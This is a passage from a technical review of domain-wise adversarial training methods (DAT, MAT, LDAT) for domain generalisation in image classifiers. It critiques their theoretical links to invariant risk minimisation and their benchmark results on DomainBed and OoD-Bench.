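No independent replication or direct successor of DAT, MAT or LDAT seems to have appeared. The two papers that introduced them share two authors, Yifei Wang and Yisen Wang of Peking University, so all the evidence comes from closely connected groups.

The closest later work is probably *Cross Contrasting Feature Perturbation for Domain Generalization* (2023), which learns perturbations intended to imitate a change of domain. It perturbs a network's hidden features instead of the input image, and adds a constraint meant to preserve the image's meaning. *Unknown Domain Inconsistency Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2024) returns to perturbing single images, but chooses the direction based on how the loss changes when the network's weights change, to imitate the worst unseen domain. The adversary in *Structured Robustness for Distribution Shifts* applies known transformations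 that leave the label unchanged, and can also reweight the data. Its perturbations are structured because the transformations are specified in advance, so the method does not rely on a shared perturbation happening to target the background.

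## Do domain-wise perturbations do the work of invariant risk minimisation?

Xin and colleagues proposed DAT because they saw a resemblance between adversarial training and IRMv1, which both amount to ordinary training plus a penalty on a gradient. If the resemblance is close enough, DAT should reject the features that IRM rejects, such as a colour whose link to the label varies between the training domains. Wang and colleagues instead tried to prove that shared perturbations reduce a model's reliance on spurious features.

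### The two penalties

Xin and colleagues start by linearising DAT. For a small radius $\varepsilon$, the worst shared perturbation raises a domain's average loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the norm of its average gradient, so

$$R^{\text{DAT}}\approx\sum_e\Big[R^e+\varepsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_{D_e}\nabla_x\ell\big\|_q\Big],$$

where $q$ is the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation, as in AT.

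The next step is to write IRMv1's penalty in the same terms. A network with ReLU units is piecewise linear, so near any image $x$ its score has the form $s(x)=k_x\cdot x+b_x$. Here $k_x$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, and $b_x$ collects the effect of the bias terms in the layers. Write $\ell'$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the score. The gradient with respect to the image is then $\ell' k_x$, and the gradient with respect to IRMv1's dummy scale factor is $\ell' s(x)$. The penalties in domain $e$ are

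$$\text{DAT: }\ \big\|\mathbb{E}_{D_e}[\ell' k_x]\big\|_q,\qquad \text{IRMv1: }\ \big(\mathbb{E}_{D_e}[\ell'\,(k_x\cdot x+b_x)]\big)^2.$$

In Proposition 3.1, Xin and colleagues describe the IRMv1 penalty as the square of a reweighted DAT penalty, in which each image's gradient is weighted by the image itself, plus a bias term.

The word "reweighted" understates the difference between the average of $\ell' k_x$ and the average of $\ell' k_x\cdot x$. Reweighting an average normally multiplies each term by a positive number. Here each term is a vector with one entry per pixel, and its dot product with $x$ is a single number that can be positive or negative. Either average can therefore be zero when the other is large.

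The bias term $b_x$ is also a problem. Xin and colleagues state the proposition for any activation function, but their proof assumes a piecewise linear network. One can extend the proposition to any differentiable network by defining $b_x$ as $s(x)-k_x\cdot x$, but then $b_x$ is just whatever makes the equation true.

If there are no bias terms, multiplying an image by $1+t$ changes its score by $t\,k_x\cdot x$, so IRMv1's gradient is the rate at which a domain's risk changes when all its images are brightened or darkened by the same factor. IRMv1 therefore corresponds to an adversary who picks one brightness factor per domain, and DAT to an adversary who picks one pattern per domain and adds it to every image. Brightening raises the confidence of every prediction, whichever class it favours, whereas adding a pattern tends to push images of both classes towards the same label.

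Another difference is that two networks with the same scores on all the training images have the same IRMv1 penalty but can have different DAT penalties, because their scores may change at different rates around those images.

### Domains with a single image

In Remark 3.2, Xin and colleagues claim an equivalence in the extreme case where every domain contains one image, so that DAT becomes sample-wise AT. They choose the perturbation $\pm\varepsilon x$, which changes the loss by $\varepsilon\,|\ell' k_x\cdot x|$ to first order. The square of this change is $\varepsilon^2$ times the IRMv1 penalty, apart from the bias term.

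But AT trains on the worst-case perturbation, and $\pm\varepsilon x$ is generally not the worst case. With the $\ell_2$ norm, the worst case points along $k_x$. For example, if a model gives shape and colour a weight of 1 each, an image where they disagree, $x=(1,-1)$, has a score of 0. Adding $\pm\varepsilon x$ leaves the score at 0, while the worst perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ changes it by $1.41\varepsilon$. The length of $\pm\varepsilon x$ is also wrong, because its norm is $\varepsilon\|x\|$. For a 224 × 224 colour image with every value at 0.5, that is 194 times the permitted radius.

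Single-image domains also prevent IRM from identifying stable features by comparing domains, because the best classifier for any one image is always a more confident one. In the toy example of shape and colour, the shape-only model has an IRMv1 penalty of exactly zero in each real domain. If every image is its own domain, the same model has an average penalty of 0.23, because it is underconfident on every image it gets right and overconfident on every image it gets wrong. The remark thus relates AT to a version of IRMv1 that penalises the shape-only model, even though that model is the correct one.

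### A linear model

Xin and colleagues do not work through an example, but a linear model with an intercept is simple enough to solve by hand. The calculations here and in the next two subsections are not from their paper. Let the score be $s=v\cdot x+b$. Adding $\delta_e$ to every image in a domain adds the constant $v\cdot\delta_e$ to every score, which is the same as changing the intercept. The DAT objective is therefore, at any radius,

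$$\sum_e\ \max_{|c|\,\le\,\varepsilon\|v\|_q} R^e(v,\,b+c),$$

and for small $\varepsilon$ the terms of the sum are

$$R^e+\varepsilon\,\|v\|_q\left|\frac{\partial R^e}{\partial b}\right|+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\|v\|_q^2\ \mathbb{E}_{D_e}\big[\sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))\big]+\dots$$

With a logistic loss, $\partial R^e/\partial b$ is the average predicted probability of the class +1 minus its frequency in the domain. The first-order penalty is therefore large if the model gives one class too much probability on average in that domain. The IRMv1 penalty is instead large if the model is overconfident or underconfident. A calibrated invariant predictor must avoid both errors.

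In the toy example, the classes are equally common, and reversing the signs of shape, colour and label together leaves each domain's distribution unchanged. The best intercept is therefore 0, and the average predicted probability is ½ in every domain, whatever the weights. The first-order DAT penalty is zero for the colour model, the shape model and every mixture of the two. IRMv1 detects that colour is unreliable because its gradients for the colour model are nonzero, at −0.087 and +0.087.

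The remaining second-order term depends on the squared norm of the weights and on how uncertain the predictions are, so it shrinks the weights on both shape and colour. It also shrinks the weight on the unseen input $u$, so in this model DAT has the same benefit under diversity shift as AT and weight decay.

Larger radii don't stop the model from relying mainly on colour. By symmetry, shifting the scores up or down by $\varepsilon\|v\|_q$ is equally harmful in both domains, so the DAT objective depends only on the pooled data. Training on domains where colour agrees with the label at rates of 0.9 and 0.8 gives exactly the same model as training on two domains at 0.85, and DAT is identical to UAT. With the $\ell_2$ norm and a radius of 1, the weights are 0.54 on shape and 0.86 on colour, compared with 1.10 and 1.73 for ERM. Colour keeps the larger weight at every radius with both the $\ell_2$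 and $\ell_\infty$ norms, so test accuracy stays at 10%.

### Cases where DAT does penalise colour

The result changes if colour varies between domains in a less symmetric way. Suppose 90% of the digits in class +1 and 30% of those in class −1 are red in one domain, while the figures are 70% and 10% in the other. The probability of class +1 given red is 0.75 in the first domain and 0.875 in the second, so colour is not invariant, even though it agrees with the label 80% of the time in both.

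A colour model fitted to the pooled data has a weight of 1.39 and is 80% confident. This matches the agreement rate in each domain, so its IRMv1 penalty is zero. Its average predicted probability of class +1 is 0.56 in one domain and 0.44 in the other, though the true frequency is 0.5 in both. Its DAT penalty is therefore $0.083\varepsilon$ per domain, while the shape model's is zero. In this case, DAT penalises a correlation shift that IRMv1 does not. But the first-order penalty outweighs the colour model's lower risk only if $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.75, which is not small compared with features of size 1.

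A nonlinear network can even make the two penalties agree. Imagine that one input measures how green the background is and another how sandy, with the value 1 on that background and −1 on the other. Let the score for "cow" be

$$s=v\,\big[\max(x_{\text{green}},0)-\max(x_{\text{sand}},0)\big].$$

Adding the same small $t$ to both inputs turns a score of $v$ into $v(1+t)$ and a score of $-v$ into $-v(1+t)$, so a shared pattern now has the same effect as IRMv1's scale factor. If the two backgrounds are equally common and have the same agreement rate with the label in a domain, the first-order DAT penalty with the $\ell_\infty$ norm equals $\varepsilon$ times the absolute value of IRMv1's gradient.

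The connection that Xin and colleagues propose can hold, depending on how the network encodes the background. The penalty is also weak here. At agreement rates of 0.9 and 0.8, $\varepsilon$ would have to exceed about 1.6 for the linearised objective to favour shape, but a perturbation of 1 is already enough to switch off a background detector. The linear approximation therefore breaks down before it can explain why a network would give up the background.

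It may not describe the real experiments either, because some of the radii that Xin and colleagues searched on Colored MNIST exceed the norm of any image. DAT's advantage there could come from effects of large perturbations that are unrelated to IRMv1.

### Why ERM uses a feature it does not need

Wang and colleagues' theorem concerns spurious features that, unlike colour in the toy example, add no information about the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why networks use such features anyway. They considered only tasks that should be easy:

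- the invariant features predict the label perfectly and have the same distribution in every domain;
- the spurious feature is independent of the invariant ones, given the label;
- the spurious feature takes only two values in training, $-B$ and $+B$, and occupies its own part of the input.

Nagarajan and colleagues found two ways in which a linear classifier still goes wrong. They call the first a geometric skew. It affects the max-margin classifier, which separates the classes with the widest possible gap. In real image data, separating more images requires larger weights. Fitting the few images with an unusual background using the object alone therefore takes only small weights, and the classifier can use the background for the rest.

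The other, a statistical skew, arises even without a geometric one. In the simplest easy task, the invariant feature equals the label $y$, and the spurious feature is $yB$ with probability $p$ and $-yB$ otherwise. The max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature for any $p<1$. Gradient descent approaches that classifier very slowly, however. Its first step moves the spurious weight in proportion to $(2p-1)B$, and the gradients then fade as the loss falls, so the invariant weight takes exponentially long to outgrow this early mistake. For the exponential loss $e^{-ys}$, Nagarajan and colleagues bound the ratio $r(t)$ of the spurious contribution to the score, $w_{\text{sp}}B$, to the size of the invariant contribution, $w_{\text{inv}}\cdot x_{\text{inv}}$. After a long enough training time $t$,

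$$\frac{K_1}{M\ln(t+1)}\,\ln\frac{c+p}{c+\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\ \le\ r(t)\ \le\ \frac{K_2}{\ln(t+1)}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are positive constants and $c=2(2M-1)/B^2$. $M$ is the largest margin of the max-margin classifier on the training data, which is at least 1. Both bounds are zero at $p=\tfrac12$ and grow with $p$.

They also tested this effect on networks. They made two copies of a set of images, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that contradicted it. Then they duplicated the matching copy until it was ten times as large. Duplicating images does not change the geometry, but both a fully connected network on digits and a ResNet on CIFAR10 came to rely more on the spurious feature.

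The ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight does not measure the error rate. With $B=1$ and $p=0.9$, the spurious weight in the simplest task approaches 1.10 while the invariant weight grows roughly as $\ln t$, so the ratio is still about 8% at $t=10^6$. But because the invariant weight is larger throughout training, the classifier is right on every example even if the correlation reverses. At $t=10^6$, it would fail only if the spurious feature became about 12 times as large as in training.

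### The theorem for shared perturbations

Wang and colleagues repeat this analysis with a perturbation $\delta$ that they add to both features of every example. Their Theorem 4.1 applies to MAT and LDAT, and equally to DAT, because it uses only the fact that the examples share $\delta$. Writing $\tau=\delta y/(2B)$, which they describe as close to 0, their lower bound on the ratio is, up to a constant factor,

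$$\frac{1}{M\ln(t+1)}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{B+\delta y}\,\ln\frac{c_1+p}{c_2+p^{1/2-\tau}(1-p)^{1/2+\tau}}\right],\qquad c_1=\frac{2(2M(1+\delta)-1)}{(B+\delta y)^2}.$$

The constant $c_2$ has the same numerator as $c_1$, and a little algebra gives $c_2=c_1\big(\tfrac{1+2\tau}{1-2\tau}\big)^{1/2+\tau}$. Wang and colleagues state that this bound does not increase monotonically with $p$ if

$$2\tau c_1+c_2+\tfrac34+\tfrac32\tau<0,$$

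and conclude that shared perturbations make a model more robust than ERM, whose lower bound always grows.

The condition cannot hold when $\tau$ is close to 0. In that case $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both close to $2(2M-1)/B^2$, which is at least $2/B^2$ because $M\ge1$. The left side is then a sum of positive numbers and a negligible term.

The proof assumes that $|\delta|<B$ and $c_1>0$, so it does not cover larger perturbations. The terms without $c_1$ or $c_2$ equal $\tfrac34(1+2\tau)$, which is positive, so the condition requires $2\tau+c_2/c_1$ to be negative. The sign of $\tau$ depends on the class, since $y$ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other.

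| Size of perturbation, $\lvert\delta\rvert/B$ | $2\tau+c_2/c_1$, class with $\delta y<0$ | $2\tau+c_2/c_1$, class with $\delta y>0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 2.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.003 | 8.02 |
| 0.9 | −0.037 | 17.30 |

The condition can hold only if the perturbation is more than about 80% as large as the spurious feature, and then only for one of the two classes. It never holds for both at once. (There is also a slip in the algebra. The derivative in the preprint's appendix gives $\tfrac12+\tau$ at $p=\tfrac12$ instead of $\tfrac34+\tfrac32\tau$, but this is positive too, so the conclusion is the same.)

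The bound averages over the classes, but for $B=M=1$ and $\delta=0.9$, the decrease in one class's term is far too small to offset the increase in the other's. At $p=\tfrac12$, the rising term increases more than 300 times as fast as the falling term decreases.

Another gap in the proof is that it bounds the spurious weight separately for each class and then averages the results, but the model has a single spurious weight, which examples from both classes update together.

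### What a lower bound can show

Even if the condition held, the theorem would not show that shared perturbations reduce reliance on the spurious feature, because a lower bound guarantees only that the ratio is at least a certain size. If ERM's lower bound grows with $p$, its reliance must eventually reach at least that level, but another method's true ratio may be far above a lower bound that does not grow. For example, zero is also a valid lower bound for ERM, and it does not grow with $p$.

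To show an improvement, Wang and colleagues would need an upper bound for DAT that lies below ERM's lower bound. Their appendix does contain an upper bound on the spurious weight,

$$\frac{1}{2B}\ln\left[\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{B+\delta y}{B-\delta y}\right],$$

but it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1, just as the corresponding bound for ERM does.

In the simplest task one can avoid bounds altogether and solve for the spurious weight. Assume that the classes are equally common and that the perturbation has an $\ell_\infty$ radius $\varepsilon$ smaller than both 1 and $B$. With the exponential loss and positive weights, the DAT objective is

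$$\cosh\!\big(\varepsilon(w_{\text{inv}}+w_{\text{sp}})\big)\;e^{-w_{\text{inv}}}\,\big(p\,e^{-Bw_{\text{sp}}}+(1-p)\,e^{Bw_{\text{sp}}}\big).$$

As training continues and $w_{\text{inv}}$ grows, the spurious weight approaches

$$w_{\text{sp}}\to\frac1B\max\left\{0,\ \tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\operatorname{artanh}\frac{\varepsilon}{B}\right\}.$$

| $p$ | Spurious weight, ERM | Spurious weight, DAT with $\varepsilon=0.2$, $B=1$ |
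|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 2.09 |

Wang and colleagues are therefore right that a shared perturbation reduces reliance on the spurious feature in this task. It reduces the feature's weight to zero when the correlation $2p-1$ is at most $\varepsilon/B$. Above that point, it subtracts a constant from the weight, which still grows with $p$ at the same rate as under ERM, so the proportional reduction is smallest when the spurious correlation is strongest.

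None of this improvement comes from sharing the perturbation, though, because sample-wise AT replaces the cosh with an exponential and reaches the same limit. Domain labels make no difference either, because two equally large domains with different values of $p$ give the same result as one domain whose $p$ is their average.

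## Benchmark results under each kind of shift

By 2020, researchers had claimed that many methods for OOD generalisation beat ERM, but they had tested them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing hyperparameters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a shared set of code and rules, to compare such methods under the same conditions. Ye and colleagues adapted its code for OoD-Bench, and both groups that proposed domain-wise perturbations followed its procedure with some changes.

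### DomainBed and the strength of ERM

For the first release, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks, covering ERM and eight other methods, seven image datasets and three validation schemes. They drew new hyperparameter settings for each of their three repeats, so their error bars include variation from the hyperparameter search, which many earlier papers ignored. The later benchmarks also used three repeats, and their ± figures are standard errors too.

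"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared ERM with the best published results on four datasets and found that ERM was more accurate on all of them. ERM raised the best accuracy from 84.5% to 85.7% on PACS, from 65.5% to 67.5% on OfficeHome, from 75.9% to 77.4% on VLCS, and from 97.2% to 98.0% on Rotated MNIST, where each domain turns the digits by a different angle. The comparison favours ERM, because the paper used a ResNet-50 and most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used the smaller ResNet-18. The paper acknowledges that rival methods might also improve with the same network and data augmentation.

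In a fairer comparison, with every method run in the same conditions, no method's average over the seven datasets was more than one point above ERM's under any validation scheme. CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains, did best with training-domain validation, averaging 67.2% against 67.0% for ERM.

IRM's results depend heavily on Colored MNIST, so the table shows that dataset separately from the other six. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains with each hyperparameter setting several times, holding out a different training domain each time, and keeps the setting with the best average performance on the held-out domains. The error bars on the six-dataset averages combine the published error bars for the individual datasets, assuming the datasets are independent.

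| Validation | Colored MNIST, ERM | Colored MNIST, IRM | Other six, ERM | Other six, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 52.0 ± 0.1% | 51.8 ± 0.1% | 69.5 ± 0.1% | 68.4 ± 0.4% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2 ± 1.2% | 36.3 ± 0.4% | 68.7 ± 0.2% | 67.3 ± 0.3% |
| Test-domain | 58.5 ± 0.3% | 70.2 ± 0.2% | 70.7 ± 0.1% | 69.0 ± 0.3% |

With test-domain validation, IRM averages 69.2% over all seven datasets and ERM averages 68.9%. IRM's lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST. Its average over the other six datasets is below ERM's under every validation scheme, mostly because of DomainNet, where IRM scores 35.7 ± 1.9% and ERM 41.2 ± 0.2% with training-domain validation. Under the same scheme, IRM is 0.7 points ahead on VLCS and Terra Incognita.

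Leave-one-domain-out validation does badly on Colored MNIST, probably because it favours networks that learn nothing. Suppose the test domain is the one where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time. Validation then scores a network trained on the domain with 80% agreement on the one with 10%, or the other way round. A network that relies on colour does far worse than chance on the held-out domain, so one that guesses at random scores higher.

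DomainBed's rules also exclude the simplest remedy for Colored MNIST, which is to remove the colour. DomainBed augments photographs by changing their colours at random and turning 10% of them grey, but it doesn't augment the MNIST datasets, because greyscale images would remove the spurious feature. In a real problem, someone who knows that colour is spurious can remove it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features, and say that it should help when it happens to cancel the spurious correlations.

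### How OoD-Bench scores a method

Only one of DomainBed's seven datasets has a planted correlation, so its averages mostly measure performance under diversity shift. Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 other methods on four datasets with diversity shift and three with correlation shift. They used ResNet-18 for photographs, partly because they expected smaller networks to show larger differences between methods. They started the ResNets from ImageNet weights, except on NICO, whose animals and vehicles overlap with ImageNet's classes. They used a two-layer network for Colored MNIST.

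A method scores +1 on a dataset if its average accuracy is above ERM's error bar, −1 if it is below and 0 if it is within. Its ranking score is the sum of these values over a group of datasets. Ye and colleagues caution that this score does not establish whether one method is definitely better than another.

That caution is necessary because the rule doesn't account for the other method's error bar, and ERM's error bar comes from only three repeats. If accuracies were normally distributed, a method identical to ERM would still get +1 or −1 on about 55% of datasets, and its total over four datasets would have a standard deviation of about 1.5. The best total under diversity shift is +2, shared by RSC, which switches off some features during training, and MMD, which matches feature distributions across domains. With 15 methods compared, one would expect a few such scores by luck.

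The PACS results show how arbitrary the score can be. ERM has 81.5 ± 0.0%, and because that error bar is so small, every other method gains or loses a point. SagNet, which is designed to make a network ignore image style, gets +1 for 81.6 ± 0.4%. The small error bar is surely a fluke of three similar runs, since Xin and colleagues got 80.6 ± 0.6% from ERM with the same type of network and Wang and colleagues got 81.7 ± 0.3%.

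The scores for Colored MNIST have a different problem, because ERM's accuracy there is 29.9 ± 0.9%, well below the 50% that guessing would give. Of the seven methods that score +1, four still do worse than guessing, and MMD is about level with it at 50.7 ± 0.1%. Only IRM and VREx are clearly above chance.

Only VREx and GroupDRO have a positive total under correlation shift. GroupDRO, which gives more weight to domains with larger losses, gets its total of +1 from Colored MNIST, where its accuracy is only 32.5 ± 0.2%. On CelebA and NICO, its accuracy is within ERM's error bars.

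No method has a positive total under both shifts. The safer reading is that few methods beat ERM under either shift. Of the 15 methods, three have a positive total under diversity shift and two under correlation shift, so we would expect none to have both even if the two totals were unrelated. Xin and colleagues instead infer a trade-off, in which methods that do well on one shift tend to do badly on the other. The scores hardly support this, since the correlation between the two totals is only −0.11.

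Ye and colleagues looked for further support in ImageNet-V2, where they had estimated a large correlation shift. They trained on ImageNet and compared ERM with three methods that they considered usable with a single training domain. ERM scored 32.4 ± 0.2%, CORAL 31.9 ± 0.5%, SagNet 31.0 ± 0.4% and RSC 28.3 ± 1.4%. As they expected, this order is roughly the reverse of the order under diversity shift. The test shows that some methods do worse than ERM on this dataset, but it doesn't show that a method for correlation shift does better, because it includes neither IRM nor VREx. It is also unclear what CORAL matched across domains when there was only one training domain.

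### IRM against ERM

The accuracies are more informative than the ranking scores. The last column gives IRM's lead over ERM with the combined standard error.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Diversity shift* | | | |
| PACS | 81.5 ± 0.0% | 81.1 ± 0.3% | −0.4 ± 0.3 |
| OfficeHome | 63.3 ± 0.2% | 63.0 ± 0.2% | −0.3 ± 0.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 42.6 ± 0.9% | 42.0 ± 1.8% | −0.6 ± 2.0 |
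| Camelyon17 | 94.7 ± 0.1% | 95.0 ± 0.4% | +0.3 ± 0.4 |
| *Correlation shift* | | | |
| Colored MNIST | 29.9 ± 0.9% | 60.2 ± 2.4% | +30.3 ± 2.6 |
| CelebA | 87.2 ± 0.6% | 85.4 ± 1.2% | −1.8 ± 1.3 |
| NICO | 72.1 ± 1.6% | 73.3 ± 2.1% | +1.2 ± 2.6 |

With three repeats on each side, a difference must be about 2.8 combined standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. Only the difference on Colored MNIST is that large. The results under diversity shift match the theory, since the IRM constraint does not restrict how a model handles feature values that never occur in training. IRM also does no measurable harm on those four datasets.

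The results on CelebA and NICO are stronger evidence against IRM, because Ye and colleagues built both datasets to imitate Colored MNIST. IRM did not beat ERM on CelebA, even though they used test data to select models. One reason may be that ERM already solves most of the problem, since it scores 87.2% in CelebA's test domain, where a network that relied on gender alone would score 50%. Another may be that the labels in both datasets are fairly reliable. Ahuja and colleagues found no advantage for IRM on a version of Colored MNIST with correct labels.

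IRM could still have a small benefit on NICO that the benchmark is too noisy to detect. NICO's test domain has 400 images, so IRM's lead of 1.2 points is about five images. For a single network with 72% accuracy, the choice of test images alone gives a standard error of 2.2 points. The benchmark can rule out a gain on NICO as large as the one on Colored MNIST, but not a gain of two or three points.

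### Adversarial methods

Xin and colleagues ran five adversarial methods on four datasets themselves, but took the IRM figures and most of the ERM figures from earlier papers. Colored MNIST accuracies are averages over three held-out domains, with models selected using test data.

| Method | Colored MNIST | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.5 ± 0.3% | 72.1 ± 1.6% | 81.5 ± 0.0% | 42.6 ± 0.9% |
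| IRM | 70.2 ± 0.2% | 73.3 ± 2.1% | 81.1 ± 0.3% | 42.0 ± 1.8% |
| AT | 57.9 ± 0.4% | 70.5 ± 0.7% | 82.0 ± 0.2% | 42.6 ± 0.3% |
| UAT | 58.7 ± 2.3% | 69.1 ± 1.2% | 80.7 ± 0.4% | 41.9 ± 1.8% |
| WRM | 57.9 ± 3.3% | 68.2 ± 1.0% | 80.4 ± 0.0% | 26.1 ± 1.5% |
| ADA | 56.3 ± 0.4% | 69.5 ± 1.9% | 80.2 ± 0.2% | 41.2 ± 0.7% |
| DAT | 68.4 ± 2.0% | 72.6 ± 1.7% | 82.0 ± 0.1% | 42.7 ± 0.7% |

They conclude that DAT "consistently outperforms ERM". It is ahead on all four datasets, but by only 0.5 points (two images) on NICO and 0.1 points on Terra Incognita, both far less than the error bars. On PACS, DAT leads ERM by 0.5 points, but sample-wise AT does equally well, so the result is not evidence that sharing a perturbation across a domain helps. DAT clearly beats both ERM and AT only on Colored MNIST.

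WRM and ADA, the two methods with the most developed theory for unseen domains, score below ERM on all four datasets. WRM is more than 16 points below ERM on Terra Incognita. WRM's guarantees require a heavy penalty on perturbations, but the hyperparameter search only covered penalty weights from about 0.3 to 3, so the adversary may have been too strong for useful training. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because AT, UAT and DAT trained for 10,000 iterations on Colored MNIST and PACS, while WRM and ADA trained for 5,000.

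On NICO, DAT scores above ERM, while AT, UAT, WRM and ADA score below it. This may not be evidence in favour of domain-wise perturbations. UAT and DAT searched the same range of radii, from 0.01 to 0.1, which is far too small to hide a background. If such perturbations barely affect training, UAT, DAT and ERM should all score about the same, so the gap of 3.5 ± 2.1 points between DAT and UAT may be noise.

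The evidence that AT itself does worse than ERM on NICO is a little stronger. AT is 1.6 points behind in this table. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it is 2.5 points behind with fixed hyperparameters and 3.5 points behind with a hyperparameter search. The precision-weighted average of the three gaps is 2.3 ± 1.2 points. This is not conclusive, but it would fit Moayeri and colleagues' argument that AT can increase reliance on backgrounds.

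Wang and colleagues ran ERM, AT and their own two methods in the same set-up, which makes their table easier to interpret. They tried six or eight hyperparameter settings per method instead of 20. Their Colored MNIST figures cover only the hardest domain and were again selected with test data.

| Dataset | ERM | AT | MAT | LDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 81.7 ± 0.3% | 82.6 ± 0.4% | 82.3 ± 0.5% | 82.6 ± 0.5% |
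| OfficeHome | 62.1 ± 0.1% | 62.1 ± 0.3% | 64.5 ± 2.1% | 61.0 ± 0.9% |
| VLCS | 74.4 ± 1.0% | 76.2 ± 0.3% | 74.6 ± 0.8% | 75.3 ± 0.3% |
| NICO | 73.2 ± 1.9% | 69.7 ± 1.6% | 74.2 ± 1.5% | 74.4 ± 1.6% |
| Colored MNIST | 28.1 ± 1.5% | 29.1 ± 1.5% | 65.4 ± 8.1% | 52.5 ± 5.4% |

Wang and colleagues point out that MAT beats ERM on all five datasets. On the four photograph datasets, the gains are 0.6, 2.4, 0.2 and 1.0 points, and none is much larger than its combined standard error. LDAT has similar gains on three of them and loses 1.1 points on OfficeHome. AT matches or beats both methods on PACS and has the highest score on VLCS. These results again give little reason to prefer a shared perturbation to separate ones on photographs with diversity shift.

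The gains on Colored MNIST are large enough to be real, but LDAT's 52.5% is no better than guessing. The comparison with AT on this dataset is also unfair, because MAT and LDAT could use any radius from 0.1 to 100, while the published settings fix AT's step size at 0.1. Runs were selected using test data, so a method with a wider search had more chances to find a network that does not rely on colour.

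### What changes with model selection

Colored MNIST results depend more on the validation scheme than on the training method. The table gives accuracy in the hardest domain, where the correlation between colour and label reverses. The ERM and IRM rows come from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, and the others from Xin and colleagues.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|
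| ERM | 10.0 ± 0.0% | 30.0 ± 0.3% |
| UAT | 10.0 ± 0.1% | 29.0 ± 0.2% |
| DAT | 10.2 ± 0.1% | 47.5 ± 2.6% |
| IRM | 10.1 ± 0.2% | 65.2 ± 0.8% |

With training-domain validation, all four methods score what a network that follows colour would. DAT gains 37 points from access to test data, but its perturbations add only 0.2 points when no method has that access. Ye and colleagues defend test-domain validation by arguing that very high training accuracy can be a bad sign when a dataset has a spurious correlation. This is a good argument against training-domain validation, but it doesn't show users how to find the better models. Wang and colleagues chose test-domain validation because it enlarges the gaps between methods, which they acknowledge are otherwise marginal.

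Xin and colleagues ran ERM and DAT on Terra Incognita under both validation schemes. Switching from training-domain to test-domain validation raises ERM's accuracy from 42.2 ± 0.4% to 45.3 ± 0.3% and DAT's from 42.7 ± 0.7% to 46.1 ± 0.6%. Choosing the model with test data therefore adds about three points to either method, while DAT leads ERM by less than one point under both schemes. In the first version of DomainBed, the same switch raises ERM by 5.5 points on this dataset and IRM by 3.0, so IRM goes from slightly ahead of ERM to behind it.

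Xin and colleagues also ran DAT on six of DomainBed's datasets. The ERM figures they list match those for training-domain validation.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 ± 0.1% | 52.0 ± 0.1% | 52.1 ± 0.1% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 ± 0.0% | 97.7 ± 0.1% | 97.9 ± 0.0% |
| VLCS | 77.5 ± 0.4% | 78.5 ± 0.5% | 77.2 ± 0.3% |
| PACS | 85.5 ± 0.2% | 83.5 ± 0.8% | 86.0 ± 0.4% |
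| OfficeHome | 66.5 ± 0.3% | 64.3 ± 2.2% | 67.0 ± 0.4% |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 ± 1.8% | 47.6 ± 0.8% | 47.1 ± 0.8% |
| Average | 70.9% | 70.6% | 71.2% |

The three methods differ by only 0.6 points on average in this comparison, which is the fairest one for someone without test data. CORAL has the highest average of the 15 methods in the full table, at 71.8%. DAT's apparently significant gain of 0.6 points on Colored MNIST is only slightly larger than the change in the ERM baseline since the first version of DomainBed, which gives ERM 52.0 ± 0.1%. IRM's figure for OfficeHome fell from 66.6 ± 1.0% to 64.3 ± 2.2% between the two versions.

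### Tables that do not match

Several published tables put results from different experiments side by side. This is most misleading for Colored MNIST, where some papers report the average over three held-out domains and others report only the hardest. The average is much easier to score well on, because when the test domain is one where colour agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time, colour barely predicts the label in the pooled training data, so ERM learns the digit and scores 73.1% or 72.3%. Only the remaining domain tests whether a method can avoid relying on a correlation that holds throughout training.

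The averages make DAT look closer to IRM than it is. DAT averages 68.4% and IRM 70.2%, but in the hardest domain DAT scores 47.5% and IRM 65.2%. DAT makes up most of that gap in the other two domains, where it scores 78.5% and 79.3%, apparently by using colour.

The VREx entry for Colored MNIST in Xin and colleagues' main table, 56.3 ± 1.9%, seems to be a result for the hardest domain only, while the other entries in the column are three-domain averages. Ye and colleagues report exactly this figure for VREx in that domain. ERM and IRM both average about 72.7% in the two easier domains. If VREx does too, its three-domain average would be about 67%, level with DAT instead of 12 points behind.

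The NICO figures changed between versions of OoD-Bench. Wang and colleagues quote an early version, which gives IRM 67.6 ± 1.4% and ERM 71.4 ± 1.3%. The conference version gives IRM 73.3 ± 2.1% and ERM 72.1 ± 1.6%, so IRM went from 3.8 points behind ERM to 1.2 points ahead. RSC rose from 69.7 ± 0.3% to 74.3 ± 1.9%, and MLDG, a method based on meta-learning, from 51.6 ± 6.1% to 66.6 ± 2.4%. Changes this large suggest that the error bars leave out much of what affects a result on this dataset.

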